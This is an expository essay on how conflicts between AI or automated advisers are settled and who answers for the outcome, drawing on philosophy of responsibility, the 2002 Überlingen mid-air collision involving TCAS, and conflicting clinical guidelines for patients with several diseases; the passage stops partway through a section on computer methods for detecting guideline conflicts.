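# When AI advisers disagree about one decision: how the conflict is settled and who answers for the result

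## How advisers come to conflict, and what accountability means

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an action or a judgment but leaves the decision to someone else, such as a doctor, a pilot, a court or an insurance company. When a decision-maker has several advisers, their recommendations sometimes conflict, and the decision-maker has to settle on a single action. If the action turns out badly, other people will want to know who answers for it.

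In an invented example, a surgeon must decide whether to remove part of a patient's lung, and the hospital runs three AI systems. One reads the scan, rates a shadow on it as probable cancer, and recommends operating this month. Another estimates surgical risk and rates the risk of bleeding as acceptable only if the patient stops taking a blood thinner a week beforehand. The third checks the patient's medicines and flags that she must keep taking the blood thinner for four more months, because it prevents clots in a stent that doctors recently placed in a heart artery.

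The surgeon cannot follow all three recommendations, even if each one is sound. This is incompatible advice, in which recommendations address different aspects of a decision and no single plan satisfies them all.

Now suppose the hospital buys another scan reader, which rates the same shadow as harmless scar tissue. The two readers have given conflicting answers to the same question, so at least one is wrong. A biopsy could show which, but it would not resolve the conflict between the operation date and the drug.

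The patient's insurer may run its own system to help decide whether to pay, and that system may recommend six months of monitoring instead. An adviser's principal is the person or organisation it works for. Here the hospital and the insurer are opposed principals. They want different outcomes, so their systems can disagree even if both have read the scan correctly. The conflicting recommendations look the same whether they come from different interests or different readings of the scan, so it helps to ask who set up each adviser, and what they stand to gain, before treating the disagreement as a technical one.

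### Why equally good advisers disagree

When two AI advisers disagree, choosing the more accurate one often isn't possible because they are equally accurate. Suppose two scan readers each answer a yes-or-no question about the same 100 patients, and each is wrong about 10. If they are wrong about the same 10 patients, they never disagree. If they are wrong about different patients, they disagree on 20, because each reader's 10 errors all produce disagreements. The number of disagreements is 20 minus twice the number of shared errors.

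| Patients both readers get wrong | Patients they disagree on | Patients they agree on | Wrong answers among the agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 82 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

If the two readers erred independently, they would share one error on average. Each is right about exactly half of the patients they disagree on, so their overall accuracy gives the surgeon no reason to side with either. The last column shows that, with accuracy held fixed, the less often the readers disagree, the more often their agreement is mistaken. Mistakes that advisers tend to make together are called correlated errors, and they make agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

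Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate models that give different answers for the same individual. Marx, Calmon and Ustun defined it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) and found real datasets on which competing models gave "wildly conflicting predictions". Yes-or-no answers can hide much of it. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that return the same yes-or-no answer in every case, although one puts a particular person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. If the risk were of cancer, a surgeon might well monitor the patient at 9.3% and order a biopsy at 40%. The paper's method leaves the user to decide how big a gap counts as a conflict.

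Medical models have the same problem. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared models across several medical tasks and found that those with statistically indistinguishable performance still made different predictions for individual patients. Higher-capacity models disagreed less because they were more accurate. Two models that are each right about 98 of 100 patients, for example, can disagree on at most 4. Models also disagree about some patients far more than others, so a hospital could run several and send only the disputed patients to a specialist. If it runs just one, the prediction for a patient they would dispute depends on which of several equally good products the hospital happened to buy, which makes it hard to say who made a mistake.

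### Settling the conflict

A hospital can set a precedence rule in advance, such as one that always postpones surgery when there is a drug warning. It can rewrite the combined plan, perhaps by finding a treatment for the shadow that does not require stopping the drug. It can apply an aggregation rule, a formula such as a majority vote that turns several outputs into one. It can let a human judge decide, here the surgeon. It can pass the outputs to a judge model, an AI model that compares, ranks or merges what other models produced. And where the parties want different outcomes, the one that loses can appeal, as when a patient and her doctor challenge an insurer's refusal.

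These methods do not all suit the same conflicts. A vote makes sense among three scan readers but not between a scan reader and a drug checker, because those two answer different questions. The methods also differ in who makes the choice. Under the precedence rule, whoever wrote the rule decided this patient's case months ago without having met her.

### Four senses of being responsible

Suppose the surgeon goes ahead, the patient stops the drug, her stent clots and she dies. People will ask who was responsible, which can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability and causality, among other notions. The distinctions matter here because these notions can apply to different people.

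Causal contribution means having helped bring about the outcome. The risk model contributed because its estimate was based on the assumption that she would stop the drug. The surgeon and whoever installed the model also contributed.

Someone who is morally responsible for an outcome also deserves blame or praise for it. Under the usual test, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson gives in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, hold that computer systems cannot be morally responsible because they lack moral agency. They cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

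Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to those entitled to ask, and to bear consequences for it. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes it as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question, judge and possibly punish the actor. In the case of the patient who died, the forum might be a hospital review board, a regulator or her family's lawyer. The person who must answer to the forum need not be at fault. Institutions sometimes designate a senior officer because of their rank or ability to explain.

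Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it too can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. Liability rules alone do not guarantee accountability. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, in which law exists but institutions have often failed to make clear who must validate, monitor and correct a system.

### Many hands

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) named the "problem of many hands": in modern government, so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected both usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. The later article explains that blaming only the organisation makes every member equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each did.

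Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. In Cooper and colleagues' summary of the argument, the problem arises at four levels. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Different groups of engineers write different parts of a system. The system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable. And hardware failures can be hard to distinguish from faults in the code. Machine learning adds more contributors, because developers often build on models that another company trained. Each of the surgeon's three advisers could involve a similar range of contributors, and the hospital becomes another by connecting them.

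Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that conclusions of this sort are "too quick" and arise mainly from the method used to reach them. Thompson would accept part of this objection, because who is to blame depends on how the outcome is described. Blame for "the patient's death" is spread across the people involved, but there may well be one person whose job was to compare the drug warning with the assumption behind the risk estimate, which nobody did.

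A good deal also depends on how one defines responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if the agent had some action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Apply this to an operation that needs approval from both the surgeon and the insurer:

- Both approve, and the operation kills the patient. Either could have stopped it by refusing, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion, and it lets each party blame the other.
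- Both refuse, and the patient dies of an untreated cancer. Neither could have secured the operation alone, so nobody is responsible.

When a decision needs two signatures, both signers are responsible for a wrong approval because either could have stopped it, but neither is responsible for a wrong refusal because neither could have approved alone. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a death-row prisoner whose clemency petition needs the support of both a state board and the governor. Having the board decide first does not make anyone responsible for a refusal, since the governor cannot overrule the board and the board could not have saved the prisoner alone. Deciding in order does help in arrangements where the last person to act knows what everyone else has done and can always correct the result.

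The definition is demanding, though. Many people would say that a board that refuses clemency to an innocent prisoner is responsible for the execution. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge a rival account under which the board is responsible, because its refusal was enough to guarantee the death.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with some machines there is no right person to hold responsible, whereas the problem of many hands is finding that person. The argument starts from the premise that it is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, control passes from maker to operator through the manual. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator answers for the result; otherwise the maker does. A learning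 machine changes its behaviour in use, so the maker can no longer predict what it will do. The operator often cannot supervise it, because it is too fast or has information that the operator lacks. Nobody then has enough control to be blamed justly.

One of Matthias's examples is close to the surgeon's case. A system looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies, and its designers have tuned it so that it almost never misses a cancer but raises more false alarms. A false alarm may do real harm to a healthy patient, yet the designers made a defensible choice. Matthias calls having a human expert check each diagnosis the "trivial solution". It fails in this example because the system is meant for places with no expert.

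An adviser, by definition, has a human or an institution between it and the action, so the trivial solution appears to be in place. This weakens the argument as it applies to advisory systems but does not defeat it. A surgeon may make the final decision, but if she cannot tell why one scan reader answered "cancer" and the other "scar", she has little basis for checking either answer.

Kiener (2025) rejects the conclusion itself, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the harm. One could support this view with Medsker and Virmani's (2026) argument in *The accountability vacuum* that what looks like a system's own decision always traces back to objectives, permissions and a deployment that people chose. Matthias could answer that choosing to deploy a system is different from controlling what it does in a given case. On Matthias's view, statistics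 do not count as control either, because a good average does not rule out an error in a particular case. This seems too strict, because a hospital that relies on a reader it knows to be wrong about 10 patients in 100 has knowingly accepted those errors, even if it cannot tell which patients they will affect.

The argument also applies less broadly than its wording suggests, because Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. Lack of control is a good reason to withhold blame, but a much weaker reason to excuse a hospital from explaining itself or paying compensation.

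Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome. Incompatible advice can pose a similar tragic choice, in which every available plan sacrifices something that matters.

### The moral crumple zone

People rarely leave blame unassigned. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and in Elish's account the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

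Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, and the autopilot stopped working, which abruptly left the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. The manufacturer had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

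Experiments give mixed support to the idea that people blame the nearest human. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes studies in which participants assigned more blame for hypothetical car crashes caused by automation than for those caused by a human driver, and blamed the automation and its manufacturer. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, on scenarios that included medicine. In the first two, people blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, whether it was a human or a machine. Both papers' results count against a simple version of the idea.

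Elish never claimed that blame always falls on the human operator. The article gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The lawsuits went against the manufacturer, and one newspaper blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline, not the technician at the controls. The experimental results are also mixed. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, found that when only one driver erred, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both erred, people blamed the machine less than the human. Advice seems closer to the case with two errors, because bad advice usually causes harm through a person who accepts it. So the crumple zone may not hold in general, but it may still be a fair warning to the surgeon. However, participants were judging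 imaginary crashes, and a review board with months to investigate may reason differently.

### "I only advised"

Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, observes that people now commonly assume advisers bear no responsibility for what others do with their advice. Thompson criticises three claims behind this assumption, based on cause, intention and role. In the hospital, these might be that the surgeon's free choice caused the death, that the adviser meant only to inform, and that informing was its whole job. Thompson objects that each claim treats one feature of advising as the only test of responsibility. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, goes further and argues that a person who intentionally creates the conditions that cause someone else's free action can be fully blameworthy for it, though not necessarily the only one to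 blame.

Both are writing about human agents, and such arguments can't apply to an AI adviser because it has no conscience. The company that sold it can make the excuse instead, by pointing to a product description that says the clinician decides. If there are three vendors, each can make the same excuse and add that one of the other systems had the decisive influence.

The surgeon can likewise offer the excuse of having followed advice. That excuse would carry some weight if every adviser had agreed, but it carries very little when they conflict, because the surgeon could have cited an adviser in support of either choice. Conflict also exposes the surgeon to blame, since the hospital's records will contain a recommendation the surgeon rejected, which will look like a warning if the patient dies.

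Neither excuse can be tested unless someone recorded what each adviser recommended, what the surgeon saw and why one recommendation prevailed. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out six kinds of record needed to reconstruct an automated decision. According to the paper, systems that follow fixed rules can supply five of the six by design, while systems in which several AI agents delegate work to one another supply none. These ratings are based on reasoning about how such systems are built, not on measurements. A hospital with three vendors and three separate logs could similarly lack the records it needs to reconstruct a decision.

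In the 2014 article, Thompson proposes addressing the problem of many hands by naming particular people in advance to oversee how an organisation is designed and change the design where necessary. If they neglect that task, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the failure. For the hospital, this would mean naming a person who answers for how conflicts between its advisers are settled. That person would need the authority to change the precedence rule or switch a system off, because without it they would be another operator blamed for a system they could not change.

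## Opposite orders in the cockpit: the Überlingen collision of 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, most of them children on their way from Moscow to Barcelona. Less than a minute before the collision, an air traffic controller had instructed the airliner's crew to descend, while an automatic system in their cockpit had instructed them to climb. The crew descended, but the cargo jet was descending too.

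The automatic system was TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It applies fixed rules that engineers wrote and does not learn from data, so it is not AI in the modern sense. But it is an adviser, since it recommends a manoeuvre and leaves the pilots to fly it. The controller is less clearly an adviser, because pilots must normally obey a controller's instructions, although the captain keeps final authority to do what safety requires.

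### How TCAS works

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, explains in detail how TCAS works. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to signals from other devices. TCAS signals the transponders of nearby aircraft, and each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. TCAS uses a series of replies to calculate how fast the other aircraft is approaching and whether it is climbing or descending. It then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest, roughly the distance divided by the closing speed, and updates the estimate every second.

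If the aircraft will pass too close, TCAS alerts the pilots in two stages. Above 20,000 feet, a traffic warning sounds about 48 seconds before the closest approach, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. An order to climb or descend follows at about 35 seconds. The pilots should switch off the autopilot, begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, TCAS orders 2,500 feet per minute.

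At Überlingen the two aircraft were closing at about 710 knots. The warning sounded when they were 9.94 nautical miles apart, which at that speed left 50 seconds. The orders came at 7.11 nautical miles, with 36 seconds left.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The cargo jet, a Boeing 757, was about 50 feet lower than the airliner, a Tupolev Tu-154M, so the Boeing's crew received the order to descend. Doing the opposite of a TCAS order is therefore more dangerous than ignoring it, because doing the opposite sends the aircraft toward the same airspace as the other one.

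TCAS receives no information about what a controller has told the crew, and in 2002 controllers' screens did not show TCAS orders. The system's designers made it independent so that it could serve as a last defence against everyone else's mistakes, including controllers'.

### The last minute

One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic. A colleague had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights, and managers had tolerated this for years. Technicians working on the computers had disabled the visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, and had also switched off the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger on their radar and tried eleven times to call. The Zurich controller was moving between two workstations with different radio frequencies, trying to guide a late Airbus to a regional airport.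 He did not notice in time that the Tupolev and the Boeing were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths.

Five crew members sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. An instructor commanded the flight and handled the radio, while the pilot he was supervising flew the aircraft. A copilot with no assigned duties sat behind them. The BFU reconstructed what happened next from voice and flight recorders, radar, and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

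| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning; the copilot is away from his seat |
| 43 | The controller orders a fast descent to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic | The captain can hear the same frequency |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain complies |
| 33 | The copilot says "It says climb"; the instructor replies "He is guiding us down" | The descent continues |
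| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the instructor confirms it | The descent continues |
| 22 | The descent continues | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 20 | The controller wrongly reports the other aircraft on the right; it is on the left | The descent continues |
| 13 | The descent continues | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot points this out | The descent continues |
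| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

### Two workable orders

Either order alone would have prevented the collision. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend. Opposite evasive manoeuvres can both be right, unlike opposite readings of the same scan. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed the controller.

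The controller saw two aircraft at the same height and told the Tupolev to descend. His choice was sensible, since the Tupolev's control strip, a printed slip of flight data, showed that it was due to descend to 35,000 feet a little later anyway. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. Twenty seconds before the collision, it showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within the normal tolerance. The next picture came 8 seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and turned his attention back to the Airbus.

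The controller could have learned of the TCAS orders only from the pilots. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when his order came, and the frequency was then busy with the controller's exchange with the Tupolev. The Boeing's crew reported the order 23 seconds after it came. Both pilots started speaking at once, which garbled the beginning, and a call from the Airbus on the other frequency covered the rest.

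The Tupolev's crew knew about both orders but apparently did not consider that the Boeing's crew had probably received the opposite TCAS order. The BFU could not establish why the instructor followed the controller, but suggested that he trusted controllers, doubted that TCAS could override a controller, or did not know that TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite orders. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. His second call then seemed to confirm their decision.

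The written rules gave the Tupolev's crew no clear answer. One document from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order, but another left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS order. The crew had passed a TCAS course but had never practised using the system in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had, but their exercises did not include a controller giving a contrary order.

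In 1998, European regulators published guidance saying that pilots should follow TCAS when its instructions conflict with a controller's. The guidance had no legal force for either airline, because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, belonged to the group that issued it.

A rule that crews must obey the controller over TCAS would probably not have helped. The controller had given the Boeing's crew no new instruction, so they had no conflicting orders and a strong reason to obey TCAS, their only warning. TCAS gives both crews compatible orders, whereas a controller in a hurry may speak to only one.

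### Why TCAS did not change its order

The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse an order if a crew did the opposite, but only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first order and at least four remained. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction already. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same rate, so they never met this last condition. Eight seconds before the collision, they were less than 100 feet apart in height.

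Engineers had set these limits so that frequent reversals would not make pilots distrust the system. They had developed a change to the reversal logic before the accident, but neither aircraft had it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter with that change and found that TCAS would have reversed its orders. The aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new order. Manufacturers later included revised reversal logic in TCAS version 7.1.

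The change makes TCAS less dependent on both crews obeying, but one crew must still follow a sudden instruction to do the opposite of what it was just doing. The change also does nothing to inform the controller.

### The warning from Japan

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board were converging near Yaizu, Japan. A trainee controller meant to tell one of them, a DC-10, to descend, but mixed up the flight numbers and gave the order to the other, a Boeing 747. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's crew followed the controller, the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended. The trainee's supervisor then tried to order the 747 to climb but used the number of a flight that was not there.

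The 747's captain saw the DC-10 and avoided it with a violent manoeuvre. The aircraft passed about 135 metres apart, and SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* (2022) reports 100 injuries on the 747. The crews at Überlingen could not escape this way because, in the dark, neither could judge the other aircraft's height or path by eye until the last few seconds.

The controller in Japan gave the order by mistake, while the controller in Zurich gave the order he intended. In both cases, one crew followed the controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system. Better controllers would therefore have reduced the number of such conflicts, but pilots would still have needed to know which instruction to follow in those that remained.

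The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) describes an interim report that June, which blamed the near collision on communication errors and manoeuvring against the automatic warning. The investigating committee asked the Japanese government to review pilot-controller communications, consider better training for controllers, and study how pilots react when TCAS activates. These requests were reasonable, but they went to only one government, and none established whether pilots in other countries should follow TCAS or the controller. ICAO's contradictory documents were still in force a year later.

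Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission issued its final report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen. It asked ICAO to make clear that TCAS orders always take precedence over a controller's instructions. It is uncertain whether an earlier rule would have saved the Tupolev, since its crew disregarded a ban already in their own manual.

### The rule of November 2003

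The BFU made a similar recommendation in October 2002, and ICAO amended its rules in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless obeying it would endanger the aircraft. This is a precedence rule, but warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground take priority over TCAS.

International procedures also bar the controller from trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, until the pilot reports returning to the original instructions. During the manoeuvre, the controller is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others that the manoeuvre affects. Under American guidance from 2001, a crew that did not respond to a TCAS order took on responsibility for the flight's safety.

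These provisions for controllers existed before Überlingen and failed there because they depended on a radio call. In May 2004 the BFU therefore asked ICAO to develop a way to send TCAS orders to controllers automatically. It is hard to say how much this would have helped in Zurich. The radar picture refreshed 20 and 8 seconds before the collision, so it presumably also refreshed at 32 seconds, just before the controller repeated his order to descend. An alert on that picture might have stopped him. But he would have had to notice it immediately, and nobody in the control room noticed an audible conflict alarm that sounded at about the same time.

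An alert might also prompt a controller to intervene when the rule requires him to stay out. The BFU doubted that the Zurich controller could have worked out a safe instruction in the time left, even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending. Seeing the TCAS orders would have helped him mainly by letting him know that he should stop giving his own.

### Why pilots may still disobey

Investigations of single encounters show why a trained pilot might disobey a rule. The Tupolev's crew had already begun a different manoeuvre. According to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*, the captain of the Japanese 747 thought the aircraft had too little thrust to climb and might stall. Neither these investigations nor the wording of a rule can show how often pilots follow it.

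That reason exposes a weakness in the rule, which excuses pilots when obeying TCAS would endanger the aircraft. A captain who wrongly believes that a climb is dangerous can therefore disobey in good faith. Removing the exception would be worse, because TCAS lacks some information about the state of the aircraft. Pilots can at least learn in a simulator how gentle the required manoeuvre normally is.

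Pilots can also misjudge what they see. The Boeing operator's manual allowed its crews to disregard a TCAS order if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain that they did not need to change path. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing but could not judge its height. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS said that pilots might also hesitate for fear of scrutiny by the authorities for leaving their assigned height. Two decades after the Japanese incident, the ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) still gave "follow the RA" (a TCAS order to climb or descend) as its most important lesson.

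### Who answered for the conflict

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS instruction. It also cited the contradictory international rules and the managers who had tolerated having only one controller working at night. By law, the investigation's purpose was to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

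Three of the states involved added dissenting statements, each emphasising failures by someone else's crew or controllers. The BFU published the statements with its appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Bahrain wanted stronger findings against the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide. Switzerland stressed that the Tupolev had descended through the height the controller assigned. Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller's orders and could have avoided the collision. It also argued that the Tupolev could not obey TCAS because it was already at 35,500 feet when the controller reported traffic above it. This second argument is weak because, according to TCAS data, the Tupolev was at about 36,000 feet when the first climb order came and took nearly 20 seconds to descend to 35,500.

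In February 2004, before the report came out, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. It was an extreme case of blame falling on the nearest human operator, which Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with manslaughter in 2006. The following year a court placed responsibility higher in the organisation, convicting four managers and acquitting the other four employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine.

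These convictions fit the BFU's findings about staffing. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, argued that the investigators should have gone further, because they offered little insight into how an air traffic company should assess the risks of major technical work beforehand. On this view, the decisive failure came before the shift, when nobody worked out what the controller would lose that night.

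The collision happened over Germany, which had delegated control of that airspace to the Swiss. In July 2006 a court in Konstanz ruled that Germany was legally responsible for Skyguide's actions and owed compensation to the Tupolev's operator, Bashkirian Airlines. The German government appealed, and the parties settled in 2013 before a higher court decided the legal questions. The ruling shows how a state might have to pay for the actions of an adviser it did not employ, but it is weak authority for holding other states liable in the same way.

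In Japan, prosecutors charged the trainee controller and the supervisor with professional negligence. Police had also named the 747's captain as a suspect, but prosecutors did not indict him. The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers in 2006. A higher court reversed this in 2008 and gave them suspended sentences of 12 and 18 months, which Japan's Supreme Court upheld in 2010. The courts found them guilty even though the captain made the final choice and could have obeyed TCAS instead.

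The Swiss court convicted managers, while the Japanese courts convicted the controllers themselves. The difference may be partly due to the facts of the cases, since the Japanese controllers had confused flight numbers and the Zurich controller died before prosecutors brought charges. None of these three proceedings tried the people who had left the international rules contradictory.

### When a fixed precedence rule works

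TCAS should take priority because it has better information during the half-minute when the rule applies. It updates its estimates every second and takes account of what the other crew has been ordered to do. The BFU concluded that pilots have no better basis for a decision at that point. Buyers of AI advisers often have no such reason to rank one above another. If two scan readers are equally accurate, always following the same one makes a hospital's decisions more consistent but not more accurate. Consistency was valuable in the air because the main danger was two crews following different plans.

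The aviation rule is also narrow, applying only after other protections have failed to keep two aircraft apart and only until TCAS announces that the conflict is over. Both advisers are meant to prevent the same collision, so following one sacrifices little of what the other was meant to protect. A hospital rule that always put drug warnings ahead of surgery would cover minor interactions as well as deadly ones, and the patient would bear the risk of delay each time.

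Everyone affected has to use the same rule. ICAO could set one for crews who had never met and worked for employers in different countries. Hospitals, insurers and software companies often write their own. A company can also update a model, which can make an old ranking of the advisers wrong. TCAS changes too, but in numbered versions that specialists can test against recorded encounters, as Eurocontrol did with the Überlingen encounter.

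Finally, the overruled adviser has to be informed and has to stop repeating its advice. A controller who hears that a crew is following TCAS must stop telling it to climb or descend. In Zurich, a message to the controller would have helped only if it had reached him and he had known to stop giving orders. AI products from separate vendors often have no equivalent signal, so a scheduling system could keep recommending an operation date that the surgeon has already rejected because of a drug warning. The hospital can connect the systems, but it must also decide what each one should do when its advice is overruled.

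## One patient, several treatment guidelines

ICAO could settle the conflict between TCAS and controllers because its rules applied to both pilots and controllers. Medicine mostly lacks an equivalent authority for patients with several diseases. Expert committees write clinical guidelines, which recommend treatments based on research, and each committee usually covers one disease. A patient with diabetes, heart failure and depression therefore falls under three guidelines, and a drug from one can be dangerous when taken with a drug from another.

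Guidelines for different diseases can give one patient incompatible advice. Each guideline may be right about its own disease, and so may any software that turns it into recommendations, but nobody has approved the combination. More than half of people in the UK aged 65 or over have several long-term conditions, according to *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (2026). In 2005, Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five common conditions. Together, the guidelines called for 12 medicines, several of which interacted with her diseases or her food.

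### How often guidelines collide

Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, counted the potential conflicts among 12 guidelines from NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Three of the guidelines covered type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure, and the other nine covered conditions that often accompany them, such as high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. A general practitioner and two pharmacists listed the drugs each guideline recommends for long-term use. They then looked up the drugs from the first three guidelines in the British National Formulary, the main reference for British prescribers, and noted warnings about two kinds of interaction. In a drug-disease interaction, patients with another condition should avoid the drug or, if that condition is kidney disease, may need a different dose. In a drug-drug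 interaction, two drugs can cause harm when taken together.

| Starting guideline | Drug-disease interactions | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Potentially serious drug-drug interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 32 | 27 | 133 |
| Depression | 6 | 6 | 89 |
| Heart failure | 10 | 10 | 111 |

The guidelines discussed very few of these interactions. The diabetes guideline covered one of its 32 drug-disease interactions and two of its 133 drug pairs. The heart failure guideline covered one of its 10 drug-disease interactions and none of its 111 drug pairs.

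The totals count warnings in a reference book rather than injured patients, so they are less alarming than they look. "Potentially serious" describes the severity of the possible harm, not its likelihood. Of the 27 kidney interactions in the diabetes guideline, 14 required only a change of dose. About four-fifths of the drug pairs involved drugs that the starting guideline recommends for only some patients. However, the study left out short-term drugs such as antibiotics, which also interact with long-term ones.

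Guideline committees cannot write about every pair of drugs, so Dumbreck and colleagues suggest estimating how common and how severe each interaction is. Statins, which nearly everyone with type 2 diabetes should take, can damage muscle when combined with ciclosporin, a second-choice drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Only 1.4% of people with type 2 diabetes have rheumatoid arthritis, so few patients will take both. More patients are likely to combine the usual antidepressants with the painkiller tramadol, because over 27% of people with depression also have a painful condition. Together these drugs can cause a potentially fatal reaction, although the risk seems to be low.

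One of the study's example patients is a 72-year-old man with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and chronic kidney disease who learns that he also has type 2 diabetes. He already takes seven drugs. The diabetes guideline lists several more, but pioglitazone is unsuitable for people with heart failure, and drugs called sulphonylureas interact with the warfarin he takes to thin his blood. His kidney function is poor but still above the level at which the guideline rules out metformin, so he can take it if his doctor monitors his kidneys. He chooses metformin and would consider replacing the warfarin later, but does not want too many new drugs at once. The doctor also stops a blood pressure drug that interacts with his statin and may be making his ankles swell.

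### Finding and repairing conflicts by computer

Software can do part of this work. A group that includes the computer scientists Szymon Wilk and Martin Michalowski has developed several methods for it. The group's paper *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Comorbid Diseases* (2013) describes one that treats the problem as a set of constraints. Someone first encodes each guideline as a flow chart of decisions and actions. Every action becomes a variable that is true (do it) or false (don't). The program then looks for values that follow one complete route through each chart and fit the patient's data.

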